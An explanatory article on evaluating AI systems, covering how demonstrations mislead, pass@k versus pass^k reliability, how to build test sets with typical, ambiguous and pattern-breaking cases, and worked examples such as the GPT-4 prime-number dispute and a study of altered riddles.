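# Testing AI systems on hard and ambiguous cases, and re-testing them after every change

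## What does a successful demonstration show, and what does it leave out?

Testing an AI system means giving it inputs, checking its responses against a standard, and using the results to judge how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried yet. Developers test a product before they release it and again after they change it, because a change that fixes one behaviour can make another worse (engineers call this a regression). Much of this carries over from ordinary software testing, but AI systems add two complications. People phrase their requests however they like, so no developer can list in advance everything the system will meet. The system may also answer the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next, even though nobody has changed it.

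Most people first see an AI product in a demonstration, such as a video, a stage presentation, or a colleague typing a question and showing them the answer. How much they learn from it depends on what the presenter shows.

### The parts of an application and the parts of a test

Users usually deal with an AI application rather than a bare model. The application combines a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to whatever it receives, with instructions, other software and data. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before any user request. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies those instructions along with context and tools, such as a search function or access to an order database. The application also draws on data such as price lists, policies and customer records. A shop's refund assistant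 and a doctor's note-taker can therefore run on the same model and fail in quite different places. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes the same point about agents, which are systems that take a series of actions with tools. It says that whoever evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together."

The model can change too, because providers update their models. Some providers offer customers who need stability a snapshot, a dated version that they promise not to alter. A test result strictly holds only for the combination of snapshot, system prompt, harness and data that was tested.

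A test case is one input and the rule for deciding whether the system's response passes. For the refund assistant, the input might be a message in which a customer reports that a parcel came a week late and asks for the delivery fee back. The rule might be that the assistant refunds the fee and nothing more. A test set is a collection of test cases that a team keeps and runs repeatedly. A trial is one attempt by the system at a test case, and the grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the response passes.

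One test case usually needs several trials because outputs vary between runs. A language model writes piece by piece, and in most products it draws each piece at random from the likely continuations, so two responses can differ at an early word and arrive at different answers. The problem is worse with agents, because an early difference changes which file the agent opens or which record it edits, and every later step builds on that.

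### What the presenter chooses

A demonstration consists of trials too, but the presenter picks the inputs, can try each one as often as necessary, and decides which attempt the audience sees. The presenter can also edit a recording.

Google's launch video for its Gemini model, from December 2023, involved most of these choices. Viewers saw what looked like a live conversation, in which a person spoke, held up objects and got instant replies. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had used still frames and typed prompts (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). The video's description disclosed that Google had sped up the responses. The prompt for one scene described a geography game and gave examples of a right and a wrong guess, but in the video the model seems to invent the game on the spot. Google said in its defence that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video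 was meant to show a range of capabilities and inspire developers. That seems to be true, but viewers still came away with a wrong idea of what the product did.

Google had published the actual prompts on its developer blog. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023), a creative director at Google, explained the trick in which a ball moves under shuffled cups. The prompt defined a notation for the ball's position and gave two worked swaps before asking for a third. Chen wrote that the model "won't always get this challenge right" and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped, but did not report how many times it failed. In September 2024, Google agreed to unlist the video after an inquiry by the US advertising industry's self-regulator, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*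 (2024). The regulator did not rule on the merits.

Even a hand-picked example can be wrong. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its chatbot at the time, by asking it which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a ground-based telescope in Chile had done that in 2004 (Fortune, 2023). Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value, as Olson (2023) reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. Google had chosen the question and had time to check the answer, but apparently nobody did. Demonstrations often lack the rule for passing that a test case has, so a wrong answer can succeed if the audience finds it plausible.

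The easiest way to check a demonstration is to repeat it with the same inputs. *Test Confirms Copilot Can't Do What Microsoft's Ad Shows* (ProPakistani, 2025) describes how The Verge, a technology news site, did this in December 2025 with Microsoft's holiday advertisement for its Copilot assistant. The 30-second commercial showed tasks such as scaling up a recipe for a large gathering and interpreting a homeowners' association's rules. When The Verge tried them, Copilot said it was highlighting buttons that weren't on the screen and sometimes stopped partway through a calculation. Microsoft chose those tasks itself, so there is little reason to expect Copilot to do better on customers' own tasks.

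### What five successes in a row rule out

Suppose a much fairer presenter picks five real customer requests at random, runs each once, and shows every result. All five succeed.

Call the system's failure rate on such requests f. The chance of five successes in a row is (1 − f)^5. If f is 45%, that comes to 0.55^5, or about 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, then, five straight successes rule out failure rates above 45% and nothing lower. A system that fails one request in five will pass this demonstration about a third of the time. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with n successes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

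| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The failure rate may well be close to zero, but five trials are too few to rule out a rate of 45%.

Even this weak bound holds only if the inputs are drawn at random from those the system will meet in use, the trials are independent, and every trial counts. Ordinary demonstrations break these conditions. If the presenter chose the inputs, no bound follows. A presenter who knows that a system reads typed invoices well and handwritten ones badly can show a thousand typed invoices, and the failure rate on handwritten ones could still be anything. This is why building a test set starts with choosing the test cases. Dropping failed takes has a similar effect. A system that fails half the time will produce five successes in a row after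 62 trials on average, which might take an afternoon to film.

Ido Pesok, then an engineer at the web-development company Vercel, used a made-up story to show how this goes wrong in practice. In Pesok (2025), *Evals Are Not Unit Tests*, a developer builds an app that counts letters in the names of fruit. Asked twice how many Rs are in "strawberry", it says three both times, and the developer launches it. A user called John asks the same question and gets two. The developer rewrites the prompt, sees ten correct answers in a row in ChatGPT, and launches again. John now asks for the number of Rs across eight fruits, and the app answers five. (The right answer is eight.)

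John's first complaint came from variation between trials, which more runs of the strawberry question would probably have exposed. His second came from a question the developer had never tried, so more strawberry runs would not have helped. The developer also made the mistake of running the ten trials in ChatGPT, while John was using the app, which has its own harness around the model.

### One success in several tries, or success every time

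Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at the carmaker Tesla, summarized the problem in programmer's shorthand: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()." In code, "any" is true if at least one item on a list is true, and "all" only if every item is. Wang (2025) recounts in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* that Karpathy rode in a prototype self-driving car in 2014 that completed the trip with no human intervention. He concluded that self-driving had arrived, but there was still a lot to work out.

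Researchers have a measure for each half of that line. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, traces the first to research on code generation in 2021 and the second to τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents in simulated customer service. If a system succeeds on a test case with probability p and the trials are independent, then

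pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a system succeeds on 75% of trials, a presenter who has time for three takes has a 98% chance of at least one success (pass@3), but a customer who needs it to work all three times has a 42% chance (pass^3). The two measures are equal for a single trial, but with ten trials they are practically 100% and 6%.

Those formulas describe a single test case. For a whole test set, both figures must be calculated for each case and then averaged, and the results depend heavily on how the successes are spread. For example, a system with an average success rate of 75% might always pass three quarters of the cases and never pass the rest, in which case pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%. If it instead has a 75% chance of passing each case on every try, the figures are 98% and 42%. A buyer can't tell from the average alone which kind of system is on offer. *On the Reliability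 of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer much as a person would, therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs, and in none.

The group of tasks that an agent completes only some of the time can be very large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows, with 20 trials each. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in all 20 trials on 44 of the tasks and failed all 20 on 77. On the other 386 tasks, about three quarters of the total, an honest recording could have shown either a success or a failure.

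Newer models differ a lot in this respect. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials, the highest share of any model, but its estimated pass^20, the chance of succeeding in all 20 trials, was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success rate, at 58.31%, but second in estimated pass^20, at 46.89%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%. If Astra's chance of success had been 58% on every task, its pass^20 would have been around 0.002%, so its successes must come mostly from tasks that it completes nearly every time. Kimi-K3 looks like the better choice for making a promotional video with 20 takes allowed. A firm that wants the same workflow done correctly every day should prefer Opus 5 or Astra, though even these were dependable on fewer than half of the tasks.

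*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that reliability had risen more slowly than capability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Not all failures are random. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* tasks, 11 of 13 agents scored a pass^3 of zero, and failures tended to recur from one attempt to the next. Recording another take won't fix a failed demonstration of that kind of task, but a presenter can leave the task out.

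### A car on a cone course

The difference between attempts is unusually visible in a test by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, in *DrivingBench*. They gave language models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla on a fixed course marked out with cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts. The figures give the share of the course it covered:

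| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, drove a car around the course in 5 minutes and 22 seconds on its second attempt, after failing to get halfway on its first. A clip of either run would be truthful but would leave out the other result.

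The two runs can't be treated as k = 2 to work out a pass@2, because the trials aren't independent. All of a model's attempts took place in one continuous chat, with a written reflection after each, so on the second attempt Astra had the record of the first to work from. The second run therefore measures performance after one practice attempt. That may be more interesting for some purposes, but it isn't what users get when they open a new chat and need the first attempt to work. The rows for Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that practice doesn't help every model, although three attempts per model are far too few to be sure. Astra completed only one run, so nobody knows how often it would finish if it started again. To their credit, Ramabadran and colleagues publish every attempt and let readers rank the models by first attempt as well as by best.

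### Filming something that works most of the time

Apple built a sales campaign on Siri capabilities in this middle range. In June 2024 it presented a new version of the voice assistant that could draw on a user's personal data and operate apps. It then advertised these features with the iPhone 16, but postponed them in March 2025. Robby Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia. At the same meeting, Walker showed Siri finding his driver's licence number on command and picking out photos of a particular child.

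There is a dispute about what the audience saw in 2024. Bloomberg reported a video mock-up backed by a barely working prototype. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac that "we were filming real working software." In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) Federighi added that the first version had been running before the presentation but never reached the quality that customers expected. These accounts are closer than they sound. Take Walker's range at face value and treat trials as independent. A film crew with three takes then gets at least one good one 96% to 99% of the time. A user making three requests in a row sees all of them work only 30% to 51% of the time. (Walker's figures date from nine months after the presentation, so the 2024 software was probably worse.)

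Buyers sued Apple, alleging that it had advertised features that did not exist. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle claims over about 37 million devices (*Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A judge approved the settlement in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid*).

### What demonstrations are good for

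One real success refutes the claim that something can't be done, no matter how many failures follow. But it shows only that the result is possible under the conditions of that demonstration. The Gemini video showed that a model could follow a ball through a series of still images with help from a typed prompt, but not whether it could follow one in live video.

Sometimes a user only needs a system to succeed once in several attempts. If a programmer asks for ten versions of a function and can reliably check them, one working version is enough, and pass@10 is the right measure. This holds only if the user can recognise the good answer and the bad ones do no harm. A refund assistant that pays out the wrong amount nine times before getting it right should not be counted as successful, because the wrong payments do harm.

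Trying a system by hand is also a quick way to learn about it. Chen's post encourages developers to change the order of the cup swaps and see what happens, which is already close to writing test cases. Anthropic's guide says that teams can get "surprisingly far" on manual checks and intuition in the early stages. Problems tend to start after launch, when users report that the agent feels worse after a change and the team can verify this only by guessing and checking.

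Demonstrations are also good at showing what people want, and the level of demand sometimes surprises their makers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Apple didn't expect consumers to be so interested in the new Siri features. The lawsuit relied on that same interest, with buyers saying they would have paid significantly less for their phones, or not bought them, had they known the features weren't available.

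## Which cases belong in a test set?

When a team tests its own product, the score depends on which inputs the team picks. Suppose an online shop has built a refund assistant that reads customers' messages and looks up their orders, then pays a refund, refuses one, asks a question or passes the customer to a member of staff. The assistant will score well on ordinary complaints about late parcels and badly on attempted fraud, so the shop could raise or lower the score substantially by changing the mix of cases. It needs to choose the mix deliberately and know what the resulting score means.

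### What goes into the set

Most messages are typical cases, which arrive often and have a clear right response. One example is a customer asking for the delivery fee back because a parcel was late, when the order record confirms the delay. Typical cases belong in a test set because failures on them affect the most people, and because a fix for an unusual case can break the handling of typical ones.

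An ambiguous case lacks needed information, has several reasonable readings, or divides competent experts. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives the example of a user who types only "returns", who may want to read the policy, send something back, or find out where their refund is. The reply is harder to grade than a typical one, but such messages belong in the test set because customers will send them.

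A pattern-breaking case resembles a familiar kind but requires a different answer. One example repeats the late-parcel complaint word for word, but the order record shows that delivery was free, or that a colleague refunded the fee yesterday. Language models can solve a well-known puzzle and then miss a small change to it, and the refund assistant may likewise issue a refund because the message looks like the hundreds before it.

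A test set should include some cases that call for no action. Anthropic learned this while testing web search in its Claude app. A team that tests only whether a model searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore wrote some questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and others it should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple. Similarly, when a customer asks how long refunds usually take, the refund assistant should answer the question without issuing a refund.

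Past failures also belong in the test set, so the team notices if one comes back. They can be typical, ambiguous or pattern-breaking, so it makes more sense to label them within those groups than to put them in a separate one.

Teams can also choose test cases feature by feature. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes doing this for Lucy, an assistant for estate agents. Its property search had separate tests for requests that matched one listing, several listings or none.

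### Checklists and contrast sets

Much of this method comes from two papers published in 2020, when most language models did a single job, such as deciding whether a review was favourable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a checklist laid out as a grid. The rows list abilities, such as handling negation or typos, and the columns list types of test: simple examples with known answers, edits that should leave the answer unchanged, and edits that should shift it in a known direction. For example, swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline shouldn't change how negative the model rates it.

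Testing with the grid revealed failures that overall accuracy had hidden. A commercial model failed 76.4% of simple negation tests with sentences like "I didn't love the food." In a user study, people with the checklist wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to existing test cases that usually changed the right answer. A contrast set is a case and its edited versions, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers all of them correctly. Across ten datasets, performance on the edited cases was up to 25% lower than on the originals. The late-parcel complaint with two different order records is a small contrast set, and an assistant that always refunds the fee will get only one of the two cases right.

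Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal failures but can't show that none remain, since nobody can write out every neighbour. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because doing so biases the set towards that model's quirks.

### Finding the cases

Real traffic is the obvious place to start, if the product has any. A random sample shows what customers send and in what proportions, which no other source can, but it can easily miss rare cases. If a kind of request makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of missing it entirely, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance.

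Somebody then has to read the conversations. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, call this error analysis and consider it the most important part of testing. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Collect about 100 varied transcripts, meaning full records of conversations that include the assistant's use of its tools.
2. Have someone who knows the business read at least 30 of them and write a free-form note on whatever went wrong. Noting the first mistake in each is enough to begin with, because later mistakes often follow from it.
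3. Sort the notes into kinds of failure and count each kind.
4. Keep reading until new transcripts stop adding kinds or changing the existing ones.

Husain and Shankar recommend reading the first 30 transcripts without an AI agent, because its early guesses can bias the reader. An agent can then help to search the rest. They also advise against writing a detailed marking scheme beforehand. Readers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends a similar exercise with 50 to 100 early outputs.

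The stopping rule works for common failures but is weak for rare ones, as the 13% figure suggests, so the team also has to search for those. Unusually long conversations, repeated attempts and negative feedback are reasonable places to look, but each favours problems that somebody already suspected. Husain and Shankar keep some random transcripts in every batch for this reason.

Support tickets and bug reports supply failures that mattered enough for someone to complain. Anthropic recommends turning them into test cases, but warns that such feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems, and seldom explains what went wrong. A test set built from tickets alone would also push a refund assistant towards generosity, because customers who get too little will write in but those who get too much mostly won't.

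Experts can fill some of that gap. The shop's fraud investigator knows tricks that appear in few transcripts, and its lawyer knows which refusals are illegal. OpenAI advises including or inventing edge cases "that are rare but costly if mishandled." It also suggests sending ambiguous or high-stakes cases from the logs to experts, whose judgments can go into the set.

### Letting a model write the cases

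Before launch, when there is no traffic to sample, a language model can write hundreds of test messages in minutes. A model asked only for test questions produces bland and repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar instead choose a few dimensions, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether the customer has written before. They write about 20 combinations of these by hand, have the model propose more, and then ask it in a separate step to turn each combination into a message.

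Synthetic cases can't show how common a failure is, because the team decided how many of each kind to make. They may also be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests that people had written. Reviewers with a research background generally preferred the generated questions and edits, apparently because these followed the guidelines more closely. But most models scored higher on the generated versions. On one of the tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on the generated ones.

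The ranking of models changed as well. On the other test, Llama 3.3 was the most consistent of five models across the human-written versions of a passage and the least consistent across the generated ones. A team choosing a model with the generated set could therefore have rejected the best candidate. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, though, and generated questions can be hard. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes a structured method whose problems challenged all 15 models tested.

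To test conversations, developers often have a model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 models playing customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent being tested succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. One reason is that simulated customers tend to give all their details at once. In an example about a return, the model gives its full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah."

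*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so teams can't correct the error by simply lowering every score. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set that includes both easy and hard tasks. For the refund assistant, the most important check would be that this set includes real customers' vague openings.

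### One assistant, two scores

Suppose the shop now has 200 test cases and tries each once. It sorts them into slices, subsets that share a property, and estimates each slice's share of real traffic by labelling a random sample of messages. All the figures are invented, but the pattern is a common one:

| Slice | Cases | Pass rate | Share of traffic | Failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
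| Typical | 80 | 95% | 90% | 450 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 60% | 8% | 320 |
| Pattern-breaking | 60 | 40% | 2% | 120 |

The assistant passes 76 + 36 + 24 = 136 of the 200 cases, so its raw score is 68%. To estimate how it does in use, the team weights each pass rate by the slice's share of traffic:

0.90 × 95% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 91%

Both numbers are correct. The 91% estimates the share of customers whose requests the assistant will handle properly, and it's the figure to give a manager who asks how well the product works. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the traffic shares and on how closely the cases in each slice resemble real requests of that kind.

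The raw score of 68% depends on the mix of cases in the test set, so it isn't a forecast. If the team added 100 typical cases with the same 95% pass rate, the raw score would rise to 77% without any improvement in the assistant. It can still be used to quickly compare two versions on exactly the same cases, and it moves more than the weighted score when pass rates on the hard slices change. If the pass rate on pattern-breaking cases fell from 40% to 20%, the raw score would drop by 6 percentage points and the weighted score by 0.4.

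Engineers need the pass rate of each slice to decide what to fix. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 published tests of language models, also recommends measuring the parts of an ability separately. Slices can be much narrower than the three in the table, such as "complaints about late delivery" or "messages in Spanish", and one case can belong to both of these.

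Neither total accounts for the cost of a failure. Suppose a failed typical case costs the shop $4 in staff time, a failed ambiguous case costs $10, and a failed pattern-breaking case costs $150 because the assistant pays a fraudulent claim or refunds an expensive order twice. Over 10,000 requests, these failures cost $1,800, $3,200 and $18,000 respectively, so pattern-breaking requests are 2% of the traffic but 78% of the cost. At the same failure rates, pattern-breaking cases would still cost the shop more in total than typical ones if each failure cost more than $15, which is 3.75 times the cost of a typical failure.

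### The prime-number dispute

The choice of test cases decided a widely reported argument in 2023 about whether GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models that then ran ChatGPT. One test asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number such as 17077 is prime. Over 500 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

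Many people were already complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to prove them right. Then the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. A model would have scored 100% by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, regardless of its ability at arithmetic.

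Narayanan and Kapoor ran the missing half of the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes, and they discarded any with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of the numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were "equally awful", and that the updates had changed only which answer each model usually guessed.

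In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues kept 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. For GPT-4, the three sets of numbers point to three different verdicts:

| Numbers tested | GPT-4 in March | GPT-4 in June | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
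| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% | Collapse |
| Composites without small factors | Almost all wrong | Almost all right | Huge improvement |
| Half primes, half random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | Marked decline |

The June figures arose because that version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on any evenly balanced set. The March figure of 84% is too high for a model that always answers "prime". If March GPT-4 got 97.6% of the primes right, as in the original test, it must have got about 70% of the random composites right.

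This is probably because most random composites are easy. In this range, about two thirds of them end in an even digit or a 5, and only about one in nineteen would have met Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions. The correct responses that Chen and colleagues quote for composites fit this explanation, since 16450 is even and 9175 is divisible by 5. On 4323, the model wrongly claimed that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder.

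Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March responses and judged the logic "mostly sound", with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at a response about 19997 that listed all the right divisors to try, then gave the answer without showing any division. Eight responses are too few to settle whether the model carried out the procedure. The accuracy figures suggest that March GPT-4 could recognise easy composites, so "guessing" is a little harsh, but none of this evidence shows that it could test a difficult number. Narayanan and Kapoor's set is the right one for finding out whether a model carries out the procedure, but it leaves out the composites on which the March version did best.

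Weighting by frequency would have changed the result again. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. Weighted that way, and with the same assumption about the March primes, GPT-4's accuracy rises from about 73% in March to 89% in June, yet the June version would be useless to anyone looking for primes. A weighted average can favor a system that ignores the rare case, which is a good reason to report the score for each slice beside it.

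More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities, which are what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it actually does with a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training that developers repeat regularly. The June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average response shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. This was a large change in behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model had lost a capability.

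The difference may not matter much to someone running a product on the model, though. In the original paper, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52.0% to 10.0%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct, but they accepted that a change like this can break software that customers rely on. A test of capability should strip the marks before running the code, while a test of a product that runs the output directly should leave them in.

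### Do hard cases make the set unrepresentative?

In the refund assistant's test set, 60% of the cases come from slices that make up 10% of the traffic. OpenAI's guide advises against test sets that don't reproduce real traffic patterns, but it also recommends including edge cases and deliberate attacks, which are rare in most traffic.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if the team uses stratified sampling, which means sampling each slice separately and weighting the results afterwards. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra members of a small group. Bean and colleagues recommend either stratified or random sampling, but found that only 17.1% of the tests they reviewed used at least one of them. Another 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was at hand. Their example is a test built from the questions of an exam that bans calculators. The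 examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers.

A 200-case test set that matched the shop's traffic exactly would contain 180 typical cases, 16 ambiguous ones and 4 pattern-breaking ones. Even if the assistant passed all 4 pattern-breaking cases, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. With 60 pattern-breaking cases and no failures, that upper limit falls to 5%. The extra typical cases would add little, since the team already knows fairly well how the assistant handles typical requests.

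The objection does apply to the cases within a slice. Someone who sets out to write pattern-breaking cases may make them harder than the ones customers send. Suppose the assistant passes 40% of the written cases but would pass 70% of real pattern-breaking requests. Using the real rate would raise the weighted score by only 0.6 percentage points, but it would halve the estimated cost of pattern-breaking failures. Past failures distort a slice in the same way, because the team picked cases the assistant got wrong. They are useful for checking a repair but not for estimating how often the assistant fails. A sensible precaution is to label every case with its source and estimate rates only from cases drawn at random within each slice.

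### How many cases to start with

Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures, and says that teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. A small set is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. If a new system prompt raises the number of cases the assistant passes from 10 to 25 out of 30, the improvement is clear without a bigger set. Detecting smaller effects takes more cases. Husain and Shankar report that sets often grow to 100 or more, and Lucy's developers ended up with hundreds of tests.

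Variety matters more than the number of cases. Fifty rewordings of the same late-parcel complaint test whether the assistant can handle different phrasing, but they cover only one situation. For a first set of 30, the shop might take 12 typical requests from its traffic, 9 ambiguous ones and 9 that break a pattern, including several that should end without a refund. It can then add a case for each new kind of failure and remove cases that no longer match the product.

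## Why do cases that break a familiar pattern expose hidden failures?

Suppose 98 of every 100 customers who complain about a late parcel paid for delivery and should get the fee back. A refund assistant that checks the order record each time will get all 100 right. An assistant that never opens the record, and refunds the fee whenever a message contains "parcel" and "late", will get 98 right. A tester who uses only typical complaints won't see the difference, even with five thousand of them, because both assistants give the same answers. The difference appears only when the tester includes complaints from customers who should get nothing, because the second assistant refunds them too.

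Researchers call paying on the word "late" a shortcut because it relies on a feature that usually goes along with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which the wording of a question often predicts its answer, so they have many chances to pick up shortcuts. A shortcut is quick and nearly always right, so a high score on typical cases doesn't tell the shop whether its assistant relies on one. That starts to matter when the mix of requests changes or when somebody works out that using the word "late" gets them six dollars.

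### Changing one detail

A matched pair is the smallest kind of contrast set: two test cases that differ in one detail, chosen so that the right answer changes. The late-parcel complaint, with and without a delivery fee on record, makes one such pair, and three simple assistants would handle it like this:

| What the assistant does | Customer paid for delivery | Delivery was free | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
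| Checks the record | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Always refunds | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always refuses | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A team that has just discovered wrongful refunds may write only test cases where a refund is wrong, and an assistant that refuses every refund will score 100% on them. The test that used only prime numbers had the same weakness.

Pairs also help explain a failure. If the assistant mishandles a long message in Spanish about a damaged wardrobe, the cause could be the length, the language or the wardrobe. But if it passes one of a pair of such messages and fails the other, none of these can be the cause, because they are the same in both.

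The altered version could still be harder or easier for some other reason. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed maths problems by making the old answer a given and one of the given numbers the new answer. One DeepSeek model's score fell from 75.0% to 60.5% on one set of problems, but a Gemma model's rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on another. Because changing the answer doesn't always lower the score, it helps to check which pairs of original and altered problems fail and how, as well as comparing the averages.

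### The Riddle Riddle

In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues applied this method to 30 riddles from the internet, changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because that is the next day.

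The researchers gave all 60 riddles to nine models, ten times each, which produced 5,400 responses. A language model acting as judge graded each answer and noted whether the explanation took the question at face value or looked for a trick. A person independently coded 240 responses and mostly agreed with the judge. The researchers also had 100 adults answer six riddles each on paper, three of each kind.

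| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, although these were meant to be easier. In 90.8% of their errors on these, the models answered as if the question contained a trick when it didn't. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on real riddles came from taking the question literally. Across both kinds, the models averaged 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so the overall score alone would have made them look about equally good at riddles.

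The answer key isn't perfect. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that some riddles had other valid solutions and accepted those too. The main result holds with or without these extra answers. In four of the 30 pairs, the key classes both riddles' answers as literal, so the answer changes but the kind of reasoning doesn't.

To check whether the models had memorised the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each one and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced 10%. The better a model remembered a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by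 0.76 on the altered version. Memorising a riddle doesn't make failure inevitable, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many as Opus 4.6 did and still got 86% of the altered ones right.

No model ran in reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, so the results may understate what some models could do. The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks, because the researchers dropped the eight trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to resist.

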